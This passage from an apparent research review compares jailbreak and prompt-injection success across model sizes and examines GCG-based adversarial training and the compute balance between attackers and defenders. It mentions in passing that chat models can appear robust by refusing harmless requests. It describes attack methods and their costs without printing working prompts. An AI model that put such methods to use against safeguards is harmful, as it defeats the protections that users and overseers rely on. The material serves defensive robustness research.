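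*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found both results, though with weaker measurements. The study sent 94 adversarial prompts directly to ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In four families, 31% to 71% of the prompts succeeded against the smaller model, and none succeeded against the larger one. On a separate set of 73 jailbreak prompts, the larger Llama-3.2 model did worse, with 36 prompts succeeding against the 3-billion-parameter version and only 7 against the 1-billion version.

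The zeros are not very reliable because the researchers counted empty replies as safe. Mistral-7B also scored 0%, often by returning nothing, although *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found it the easiest of seven models to jailbreak. The result on the second set is also rough, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama failed to answer 31 of the 73 prompts in time and the 3-billion-parameter Llama failed to answer 20. Among the prompts each model answered, the figures are 17% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger.

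Wang and colleagues also found Llama-3.2-3B easier to jailbreak than Llama-3.2-1B, both with human-written templates (16.9% against 7.4%) and on average (39.3% against 29.1%). Pal found the 1B model easier to jailbreak (65.6% against 53.8%). The two experiments differed in their template collections, judge, compression and method of choosing tokens, and any of these differences could have reversed the order.

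### Recognizing harm and following instructions

Wang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to abilities that grow with model size. A larger model may learn from safety training to recognize more harmful requests, but it also follows long or indirect instructions better, including an attacker's.

A simple formula captures the tension. A disguised request succeeds if the model understands what the attacker wants and then does not refuse. Let u be the chance that it understands and r the chance that it refuses a request it has understood. Then

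ASR = u · (1 − r)

Every model understands a plain harmful request, so the outcome depends only on whether the model refuses. A disguised request is harder both to understand and to recognize as harmful.

| Model | u, plain | r, plain | ASR, plain | u, disguised | r, disguised | ASR, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 48% |
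| Large | 1.0 | 0.95 | 5% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 30% |

The large model is the hardest to jailbreak with plain requests, but the small model is the hardest to jailbreak with disguised ones. The medium model does worst on disguised requests because it has learned to follow them but not yet to recognize the harmful requests they contain. A researcher testing only the small and medium models would conclude that larger models are easier to jailbreak, while one testing only the medium and large models would conclude the opposite.

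There is direct evidence that small models fail to understand some attacks. Wang and colleagues scored how relevant each reply was to the attacker's request, and found that the model families that resisted complex attacks best also gave the least relevant replies. For instance, an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation succeeded less than 10% of the time against the MobiLlama models, apparently because the models lost track of the subject. Small models also resisted jailbreaks written in rare languages, mainly because they could not understand those languages.

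The evidence on recognition is more limited. Pal compared the internal activity of two models on 120 pairs of refusals and compliant answers, measuring the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them. Templates reduced this distance from 6.78 to 3.97 in Phi-3.5-mini and from 1.58 to 0.36 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the internal activity for refusing and complying became almost the same. This fits the idea that a template blurs the line between harmful and harmless requests more in a weaker model. But Phi-3.5-mini is 7.6 times larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B and comes from a different family, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

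The formula does not explain everything. The suffixes that GCG finds are often meaningless strings, so it is not obvious why a model that understands text better would obey them more often. Yet GCG grew more successful with size among the models trained to imitate DeepSeek, while Howe and colleagues found the opposite among the Qwen2.5 chat models. A difference in safety training is the more likely cause, since it can change the refusal rate even when size stays the same.

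Wang and colleagues report an average ASR of 41.7% for one version of MiniCPM-2B and 60.5% for another that had an extra stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Across seven versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama chat model, average ASR ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%. These differences between models of the same size are larger than any difference in average ASR between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

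### When weakness looks like safety

Jailbreak tests usually count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply. Tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) usually count it as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task, so an agent can look secure because it is incompetent.

In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) tested Qwen agents with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on simulated banking, office, travel and messaging tasks. Their attacks were prompt injections, so the rates are not comparable with those above. They also measured how often each agent completed ordinary tasks without an attack.

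| Agent's parameters (billions) | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR | Progress toward the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| 14 | 27.7% | 18.7% | 28.8% |

The smallest agent is by far the safest by ASR alone, but it also failed nine out of ten ordinary tasks. The last column shows how many of the attack's required steps each agent carried out, even when it did not finish, and the smallest agent rarely started the attack.

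Attacks succeeded less than half as often against the 14-billion-parameter agent as against the 4-billion one, even though the larger agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks. Incompetence therefore probably explains little of the low attack success rate against the largest agent, though it explains most of the low rate against the smallest.

The opposite error affects chat models. Wang and colleagues found that many successful attacks on weak models produced text of little use to an attacker. In the weaker half of the families, most models repeated themselves heavily, and one TinyLlama model answered a harmful request by repeating a generic phrase. A judge that counts attempts to comply gives such an answer the same score as a detailed one from a large model. A 60% ASR on a model with one billion parameters therefore represents less danger than the same ASR on a model with 70 billion.

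### One family, four results

Four studies tested Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes.

| Study | Sizes (billions) | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | 0.5 to 14 | GCG | Each larger model resisted better |
| Pal | 0.5, 7 and 72 | Fixed templates | ASR fell from 70.8% to 51.2% to 12.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 and 3 | Average of 12 attacks | ASR was 40.5% at 0.5 and 43.2% at 3 |

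In the fourth study, *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimized a separate attack for each target they could run themselves. The attack success rate rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then fell. In two other model families, it peaked at 9 billion (Qwen3.5) and 12 billion (Gemma). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain capacity to parse a complex attack and more to infer the intent behind it, but they did not test this.

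The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was the hardest model to attack in one study and the easiest in another. Howe and colleagues counted only questions that a model had refused before the attack and used meaningless suffixes, while Wu and colleagues started from prompts designed as jailbreaks. A capable model is more likely to follow a well-written jailbreak, which would explain at least part of the contradiction.

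Pal offers four reasons for the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues: the templates were fixed, not optimized; the smallest models were much smaller; the Llama family mixed two releases; and the models chose their tokens differently. The smaller models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the largest drop in Pal's data came between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which Mazeika and colleagues found no change.

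A fifth possibility, which remains a guess, is that the newer families differ from the older ones. Developers have put more work into safety training since 2024. If that training works better in large models, as Howe and colleagues suspect, robustness could rise with size in Qwen2.5 even though it showed no such trend in earlier families.

Measured robustness also depends on which requests are tested. With templates, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 76% of Pal's requests about fraud but only 25% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two benchmarks with different mixes of topics could therefore produce compliance rates for the same model that differ by tens of percentage points.

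Results are most consistent for plain harmful requests, which larger models in a family usually refuse more often. Against fixed jailbreak templates, the larger model was more resistant in Pal's experiment, most clearly at 70 billion parameters, but the smaller model was more resistant in some comparisons below 5 billion. Attacks that depend on a model's reasoning or its skill at following instructions often work better on the larger model, and this pattern is not limited to small models. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were easier to jailbreak than the 7-billion and 8-billion versions, respectively.

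Differences between model families are usually at least as large as any of these trends. Wu and colleagues attacked eleven models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, and the ASR of their strongest method ranged from 50.1% to 74.8%. Someone choosing between a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model from different developers would learn more about their robustness by testing both than by comparing parameter counts.

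## Does adversarial training work better on larger models?

Larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given attack success rate (ASR), but each round takes more compute, and the total compute is usually higher. Howe and colleagues found this by adversarially training Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 to 7 billion. They had already found that size alone is an unreliable defense. Between 2024 and 2025 they described the effect of size on adversarial training in three different ways, mostly because they measured it differently.

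### The objective

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from research on images, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an input, such as an email, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The attacker changes the input by δ, chosen from a set S of permitted changes. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, S contains every ten-token string that an attacker could add to the end of the text. The loss L rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner "max" finds the permitted change that produces the highest loss, E averages that loss over the training data, and the outer "min" adjusts the parameters to make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max".

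Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for text. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, and the longest search Howe and colleagues used during training tries about 8,000. The model learns to resist the strings the search found but may still fail on others.

The 2017 work, which trained image classifiers of different widths, also gave an early reason to expect larger models to benefit more. When trained against a strong attack, the smallest networks either learned nothing useful or lost accuracy on unaltered images, while networks with more capacity reached a lower value of the training objective. Networks trained on a weak, one-step attack learned to resist only that attack.

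### One round, step by step

Howe and colleagues started from classifiers that they had already trained on clean data, and repeated four steps:

1. Run GCG against the current model on part of the training data.
2. Add the 200 resulting attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, drawn partly from the pool and partly from 20,000 clean examples.
4. Save a checkpoint, so that the model can be tested later as it stood after that round.

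Training includes clean examples because a model trained only on attacked ones would forget the original task, as Gleave (2024) explains in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the project. The share of attacked examples rises to 80% by the fourth round and stays there. From the fifth round, the pool holds more examples than the model needs, so the sampling favors recent ones and those on which the model does worst.

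Howe and colleagues also strengthened the attack during training, raising the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64. With a fixed number of steps, the model soon resists almost everything the search finds and has little left to learn from. The researchers trained the smallest models for 60 rounds, a billion-parameter model for 8 and the largest for 5, to make total compute more similar across sizes.

| Round | Attacked examples used | Clean examples used | GCG steps, smallest Pythia | GCG steps, largest Pythia |
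|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 11 | 42 |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 12 | 53 |
| 5 | 800 | 200 | 13 | 64 |

(The step counts follow from the published schedule, rounded to whole steps.)

Five rounds of adversarial training therefore differ by model size. By the fifth round, the largest model has finished its training, and it has trained on attacks about four times as long, on average, as those used to train the smallest.

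### Large gains at every size

Adversarial training quickly made models of all sizes more robust. On several tasks, the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. That attack is twice as long as the longest one used in training, so the robustness extended to longer attacks than the models were trained on.

*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier manuscript from the same project, gives more detail for spam filters of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Before adversarial training, a 12-step GCG attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models and more than 75% of the time against the three smallest. After five rounds, or 5,000 training examples, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% of the time against the three largest.

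The same manuscript compares adversarial training with increasing model size. On IMDB, the task where size helped most, moving to much larger models cut the ASR from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2% and used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. For a developer worried about this kind of attack, adversarial training takes far less compute than training a bigger model.

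Adversarial training usually maintained or improved the Pythia models' accuracy on clean data, even for the classifier with 7.6 million parameters. In the image experiments, by contrast, small networks lost accuracy or failed to learn. The difference may be because the Pythia models had already been pretrained and trained as classifiers, and because most of the tasks were easy.

### Fewer rounds, more computation

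Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer training examples but more computation than smaller ones to become robust.

A compute calculation in the 2024 manuscript shows how both can be true. It uses an early recipe from the project, which starts with 2,000 training examples and adds 200 attacked ones per round. The models train on eight examples at a time, so round i takes 250 + 25i batches. Suppose a model with 44.7 million parameters reaches a given ASR after four rounds, and one with 17.6 million needs eight.

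| | 44.7 million parameters | 17.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 8 |
| Batches | 1,250 | 2,900 |
| Batches × parameters | 55.9 billion | 51.0 billion |

The larger model needs half the rounds but about 9% more computation. On these figures, halving the rounds saves computation only if the larger model is less than 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen2.5, so it would need far fewer rounds to use less computation.

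This calculation leaves out the search for attacks, which takes more compute than the training itself. Howe and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter for each token in training, and two when the model only reads a text. In their final recipe, each GCG step tests 128 candidates. By these estimates, a 64-step search on 200 examples takes up to about 560 times as much compute as training on 1,000 examples. The real ratio is lower, because a search that changes only the end of a text can reuse most of its earlier calculations. Search and training both take more compute on a larger model.

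Sample efficiency matters more when human red-teamers write the attacks used for training, a case Howe and colleagues mention in their July 2024 post. A person's time costs the same whether the target has one billion parameters or 100 billion, so a model that learns more from each attack saves money. They didn't test this with human attacks, though, and a model might learn from a cleverly worded request at a different rate than from ten strange tokens.

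### Proportional or more effective?

Howe and colleagues make two claims in their 2025 paper that seem to conflict. In the results, they write that large and small models benefit proportionally from adversarial training, so large models keep any advantage they started with but do not increase it. In the conclusion, they write that "adversarial training becomes more and more effective on larger models".

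*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper from 2024 by Howe, Zając and colleagues, reports that larger models respond "substantially more effectively" to adversarial training. The longer manuscript, also from 2024, reports that adversarial training narrows the gap between small and large models. The accounts therefore disagree on whether the gap widens, narrows or stays the same.

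Each claim fits a different measure.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ASR after the same number of rounds | Lower for larger models |
| ASR after the same number of operations | Higher for larger models |
| Rate of improvement as the share of pretraining compute spent on adversarial training grows | Similar at all sizes |
| Gap between sizes after training | Pythia models keep their initial gap; Qwen2.5 models differ less |
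| Compute an attacker needs, if each developer spends the same share of pretraining compute | Higher for larger models |

The "proportional" claim describes the third and fourth rows. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack starts with an ASR of 90% against a small model and 50% against a large one. In odds (successes per failure, as in Pal's comparison), that is 9 and 1. If adversarial training cuts the odds twentyfold for both, the small model ends at 31% and the large one at 5%. The small model improved more in percentage points, and the gap shrank from 40 points to 26. But the attack's odds are still nine times higher against the small model, as they were before training. The 2024 manuscript's "narrower gap" and the 2025 paper's "proportional benefit" can both describe this result.

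The example also shows why the larger model needs fewer rounds. It starts with a lower ASR, so it reaches any given ASR first even if both models improve at the same rate.

The conclusion's claim is about the fifth row, the effort an attack takes, which depends on the larger model's starting advantage as well as on the training. By that measure, a larger model is harder to break after adversarial training even if it does not improve faster than a smaller one. A fixed share of pretraining compute is also much more compute for the larger model. For a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters, it is almost 900 times as many operations as for the one with 7.6 million, since both learned from the same amount of text. The share is the right measure for a laboratory that already plans to train a huge model and wants to know how much robustness another 1% of its compute will add. A laboratory that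 has a fixed amount of compute and could adversarially train either a small or a large model should count operations, and by that measure the small model does better.

The workshop paper's stronger wording is based on the first row. In those experiments, the researchers trained all sizes for the same number of rounds against a 10-step GCG attack, then tested the IMDB models against a 30-step version. The smaller models leveled off at an ASR of around 50% after ten rounds, while the larger ones reached 50% after three rounds and fell below 20% after ten. The gap was smaller on Spam, where even the small models fell below 30%. When the researchers continued to 30 rounds, larger models appeared to settle at a lower ASR than smaller ones.

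In this early experiment, unlike the final one, every model faced attacks of the same length, so the large models' lead per round cannot come from a tougher training schedule. But the largest model had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers warned that the smaller models might catch up if they trained for many more rounds on the same compute budget. In the later experiments, the smallest models trained for 60 rounds, and the researchers claimed only a proportional benefit.

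The evidence supports a modest version of the workshop claim, that a larger model gains more robustness from a given number of attacked examples, but it does not support the idea that adversarial training can fix large models and not small ones, at least against the attack used in training.

### Attacks the model has not seen

Developers do not know which attacks their models will face, so it matters how well adversarial training protects against attacks it did not include. Howe and colleagues changed the attack in several ways, and larger size helped against only some of these changes.

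| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | Protection carries over at all sizes |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Larger models do better |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size does well reliably |
| Random strings at the end | GCG, string at the end | Smaller models gain more, but all remain weak |

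Models trained against GCG were also tested on BEAST, the weaker attack in these experiments. BEAST's strings were 25 tokens long, compared with 10 for the GCG strings used in training. The models resisted BEAST about as well as their resistance to GCG would suggest, regardless of size.

Howe and colleagues next moved the adversarial string from the end to a point 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies, such as the email. Larger spam filters kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Gleave calls this one reason to choose a larger model even if it is hardly more robust before adversarial training.

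The model size at which protection starts to carry over depends on the task. On Spam, even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was robust to the moved string, as were Pythia models of about that size. On Harmless, a much harder task, the same Qwen2.5 model was not.

When the attack string came at the start of the text, no model resisted it reliably. Howe and colleagues suggest that models larger than those they tested might cope with this bigger change. They ran this test with only one random seed because it takes a lot of compute. Changing the first tokens alters the model's calculations for every later token, so the search can reuse very little.

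In the July 2024 post, the researchers guess that a model may learn a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious, which would fit the results for position. That rule would work against BEAST, would have to be extended to cover a string slightly before the end, and would be useless against one at the start. If so, larger models may learn a somewhat more general rule that is still tied to where the attack usually appears. Nobody has looked inside the models to check.

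In the July 2024 post, training on random strings made models more robust to a 10-step GCG attack only if they were large enough, with a jump at around 100 million parameters. The same project's 2025 paper reports the opposite pattern, with the ASR against small models falling from above 95% to below 75% while larger models gained little.

The two tests were quite different. The later one used a far stronger attack, 128-step GCG, and gave the smallest models up to 250 rounds of training while the largest got five. Howe and colleagues offer another explanation for the later result. Training on random strings may teach a small model to treat odd endings as suspicious, which is enough to stop some attacks. A larger model may already do this, so it would need training on more sophisticated attacks to improve further.

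The result is of little practical use for choosing a model size, because the attack still works about 70% of the time. In the 2024 manuscript, the attack success rate for most of the models on Spam and IMDB never fell below 50%. The result is more useful for choosing a training attack. Training on a strong attack protected models against a weaker one, but training on a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one, much as training on one-step attacks had failed to protect image classifiers against stronger attacks.

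### What nobody has tested

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers. They attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 but did not adversarially train them, so the experiment does not directly test whether adversarial training stops jailbreaks better in larger chat models.

Chat models could behave differently, partly because they can lower their ASR by refusing harmless requests too, and partly because jailbreaks take many forms besides short suffixes. Answering a question after the talk, Gleave guessed that enough adversarial training could stop attacks that use meaningless suffixes, but that persuading a model through a persona might become a bigger problem as models get more capable.

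*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without adversarially training them. Breaking the larger models took 20 times as much compute with GCG and 2.8 times as much with a set of jailbreak templates, yet the attack success rate (ASR) was similar across sizes. An experiment on adversarially trained chat models would therefore need to record the attacker's compute as well as the ASR, or it could miss the effect of size.

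The experiments are also limited in model size, as many of the published curves stop at or below 7 billion parameters (6.7 billion for Pythia on Spam, 2.6 billion for Pythia on IMDB and 7 billion for Qwen2.5). Pal's steepest fall in ASR for ordinary chat models came between 7 and 72 billion parameters, a range these experiments do not reach. The largest models had only five rounds of training, and the 30-round runs, in which models settled at different levels, included none above about a billion parameters. It is therefore unclear how robust the larger models would eventually become.

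GCG is also a slow way to produce training examples. Latent-space methods disturb a model's internal activity directly instead of searching for tokens, and Howe and colleagues note that they need less compute to find useful attacks. They think such methods might shift the compute balance in the defender's favor. A method that needs less compute would reduce the compute disadvantage of large models in absolute terms, but the experiments do not show whether it would also change how much robustness models of each size gain from a round of adversarial training.

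## Who gains when attackers and defenders both spend more?

Howe and colleagues found that the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute, at every model size they compared. Larger models also took more compute to attack, and the researchers think defenders could eventually get ahead if that trend continues. Their data support the finding that attackers gain at each size much better than the forecast that defenders could get ahead.

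### The offense-defense plot

The researchers used the checkpoints saved after each round of adversarial training of the Pythia spam filters. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much compute GCG needed to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% and plotted it against the compute already used for adversarial training. Each model's curve runs from left to right as its training continues.

The researchers measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The defender's compute covers both the training and the search for attacked examples, and the attacker's covers the attack on one email. The researchers divided both by the model's pretraining compute, which they put at 1.8 trillion operations per parameter for Pythia. The ASR is rarely exactly 2% at the end of a GCG step, so they interpolated. If the ASR were 1% after six steps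 and 3% after seven, they would count 6.5 steps.

On the Spam plot in an earlier version of the paper by Howe and colleagues, where the axes are readable, adversarial training takes between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² of pretraining compute, and an attack on one email takes between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The attack therefore takes roughly 10,000 times less compute than the defense. But the developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every email. Attacking 10,000 emails would take about as much compute as the defense, and about 200 of them would get through.

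### What a slope below 1 means

Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot is a power law. If D is the defender's compute and A is the compute the attacker needs for a 2% ASR, then

A = c · Dˢ

where s is the slope and c sets the height of the line. If the defender doubles D, the attacker's bill becomes c · (2D)ˢ, which is 2ˢ times what it was. With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's spending also doubles the attacker's. All the slopes in the plot are below 1, but Howe and colleagues show them only as curves and do not list their values. The slopes in this table are invented.

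| Defender spends | Attacker must spend, s = 0.5 | Attacker must spend, s = 0.8 | Attacker must spend, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 6.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 40 times | 100 times |

With a slope of 0.5, the defender has to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's.

To see what happens to the ASR when both sides double, we also need to know how fast attacks improve with compute. Howe and colleagues found a regular relation between the two and wrote it as

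ASR / (1 − ASR) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

where κ is the attacker's compute, b sets the starting level, and a says how fast the odds of success grow. Suppose a is 1, the slope s is 0.5 and the ASR is 2%. After both sides double, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much compute to stay at 2% but has twice as much. The odds of success therefore rise by a factor of 2/1.41 = 1.41, and the ASR goes from 2% to 2.8%. After ten doublings on each side it would be about 40%, if both power laws held that far.

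The first small amount of adversarial training still helps a great deal. An attack that used one millionth of pretraining compute succeeded on 50% of emails before adversarial training, and on less than 10% after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute. Because the slope is low, each later doubling of adversarial training compute less than doubles the compute the attacker needs.

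All this assumes the attacker uses the attack the model trained against. Howe and colleagues report that the slope is even worse for the defender when the attack or its position in the text changes.

### Why larger models help the defender

The curves for larger models tend to lie further up, where the attacker needs a larger share of the model's pretraining compute, and further left, where the defender needs a smaller share to get the same protection.

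This can happen even though every individual slope is below 1. Write P for a model's pretraining compute. On the plot's axes, the power law becomes

A/P = c · (D/P)ˢ

Suppose a developer always keeps adversarial training compute at the same share of pretraining compute, D/P. The right-hand side then changes only if c does. If a new model is ten times larger, so that P grows tenfold, and c stays the same, A and D also grow tenfold. The attacker's and defender's compute therefore stay in proportion, as they would with a slope of 1. If the curve also shifts up, raising c by half, the attacker's compute grows 15-fold while the defender's grows tenfold.

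Attacking a larger model takes more compute because every attack has to run the target model. The attack may also need more steps. Before adversarial training, GCG needed more steps to reach a given attack success rate on larger Pythia models, but about the same number on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Gleave adds that each further increase in attack success takes more compute against larger models.

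The plot counts only adversarial training as the defender's spending, although pretraining takes 100 to 10,000 times as much compute. A company that built a larger model only to make it harder to attack would have to count pretraining too, and would lose most of the apparent advantage. (Developers can also spend compute while a model is answering, by letting it reason for longer, which this plot leaves out.)

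Canale estimated the size of the leftward shift by reanalyzing the public Pythia data. The compute needed to bring the ASR below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training compute (between 2.6 and 6 times). Its pretraining takes ten times as much compute, so the ratio of adversarial training compute to pretraining compute falls by about 60%.

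### How far can the trend be trusted?

Howe and colleagues say that attack will require more compute than defense in the limit of increasing model size. That limit is very far away if we compare the whole defense with an attack on one email. On the Spam plot, attack compute varies about 100-fold across a nearly 900-fold range of model sizes and all amounts of adversarial training. Even if size alone caused that whole rise, closing a 10,000-fold gap while the share of compute spent on defense stayed constant would take two more 900-fold increases in size, to about five quadrillion parameters. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts already uses about as much compute as the defender, so the number of attempts matters more than the trend.

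The 2% threshold also makes the curves noisy. The researchers tested each checkpoint on 500 examples, so 2% is at most ten successful attacks. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be 1% or 3% when the measured rate is 2%. Those ten emails are also the easiest to attack, and the compute needed to attack a typical email successfully may follow a different curve.

The curves may also understate what adversarial training achieves. If GCG never reached a 2% success rate within its maximum number of steps, the interpolation returned no value and the checkpoint was missing from the plot, which is most likely to happen to the most robust checkpoints.

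The trend also depends on the task and the attack. Before adversarial training, extra compute generally helped the GCG attacker less against larger Pythia models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful, and Harmless, but model size made almost no difference on PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST on Spam, extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models.

The positions of the Qwen2.5 curves also depend on how much data each model trained on. The researchers did not know these amounts, so they estimated 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for each of the others. By those estimates, the same number of GCG steps is 1.7 times as large a share of pretraining compute for a larger model as for the smallest. If the estimates are wrong, part of the shift between the smallest model's curve and the rest is wrong too.

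Canale gives a more general reason for doubt. Adversarial training may have to deal with several weaknesses at once, and the effort for each may grow with model size at its own rate. The total effort is then a sum of power laws. Canale proves that the exponent of this sum can only rise as models grow, because the fastest-growing part makes up an increasing share of the total. A fit to small models then underestimates the exponent for large ones.

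In an invented example, the defense effort is 100·n^0.5 + n^1.2, where n is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The first term could represent a common weakness that larger models easily learn to avoid, and the second a rare one that gets harder to remove as models grow.

| Model size, n | Effort from first term | Effort from second term | Total | Exponent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
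| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 3,981 | 7,143 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15,848,932 | 15,948,932 | 1.12 |

Defense gets relatively easier with size over the first thousandfold range and harder over the next. Someone who measured only the first range would find an exponent of 0.62, close to the one for Pythia, and miss the reversal. We can't tell from the Pythia data whether a second term like this exists. Canale also notes that the adversarial training recipe varied with model size, and makes no claim about frontier models.

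### How much compute does a jailbreak take?

The spam filter experiments measure the balance between training and attack compute, but spam filters are not chat models. *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) measured the attacker's compute for chat models. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each model, gave each attack up to ten tries per request, and added up the FLOPs. Their main measure is the average compute per request when the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The table gives this in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs) for three Qwen2.5 chat models.

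| Parameters (billions) | GCG, TFLOPs | GCG, TFLOPs per billion parameters | Templates, TFLOPs | GCG, ASR after ten tries | Templates, ASR after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 40 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 173.7 | 58 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 | 399.7 | 57 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so the same calculation on it takes about 14 times as many operations. That leaves a factor of 1.4 (20/14) for any added resistance. On a logarithmic scale, the extra operations per calculation account for 88% of the increase in compute.

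The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from compute per billion parameters (third column), which rises from 40 to 58 TFLOPs between the two smaller models and then stays level. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the attacker used more compute only because the target was larger.

Templates needed 2.8 times as much compute against the largest model, although running the model took 14 times as much. The increase was smaller partly because an 8-billion-parameter model judges each attempt, and it uses the same compute whatever the target. The target accounts for only a small share of the compute. Generating a 250-token reply on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 TFLOPs, whereas one GCG step takes about 180 because it tests 128 candidate suffixes.

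The effects of running compute and resistance cannot be separated more finely because the published totals do not match the published formulas. Under those formulas, a single verdict from the judge at the stated length of about 2,000 tokens would take 32 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for the whole template attack on the smallest model.

Neither attack takes much compute. GCG took 3 to 10 hours for all 200 requests on one graphics processor, depending on the model, or at most three minutes per request. The template attack took up to an hour, or at most 18 seconds per request. A 20-fold rise in compute may deter somebody who attacks millions of inputs, but it will hardly deter somebody who wants one answer. GCG ran for only ten steps instead of the standard 500, so its ASR of 73% against the 7-billion-parameter model is not an upper limit.

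The high success rates after ten tries may partly reflect the judge's mistakes, because an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of the ten replies. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent, it would record a success on about 40% of requests even if the attack never worked.

### When more training does not help

*Risk Under Pressure* also compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. The developers first trained it to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally to solve problems with checkable answers.

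| Version | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% success | GCG, ASR after ten tries | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% success | Templates, ASR after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| After imitation | never reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| After preference training | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| After problem-solving training | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |

The imitation stage did far more to stop GCG than increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters did, but later stages undid part of the gain. A developer could therefore spend more on training and end up with a model that is easier to attack.

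Safety training can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a 4-billion-parameter model with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Templates needed slightly more compute against it than against the ordinary version (24.5 TFLOPs instead of 21.2), but GCG succeeded on 67% of requests instead of 36%. The researchers suspect that the extra training covered only natural-language requests, while GCG searches for strings that look nothing like them. Howe and colleagues saw something similar when they trained classifiers on random strings and then attacked them with GCG.

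An attacker can also save compute by optimizing the attack on a small model with public weights instead of on the large target. Suffixes optimized on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded on 15% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. This rate rose quickly during the first few steps and then leveled off, so further optimization added almost nothing. The attacker lost most of the success rate that optimizing directly on the larger model would have achieved.

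### When skill matters more than compute

GCG gets stronger by trying more strings. Many other attacks depend on how well the attacker can write, and a more skilled attacker may succeed without using more compute. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's skill matters by having language models jailbreak one another.

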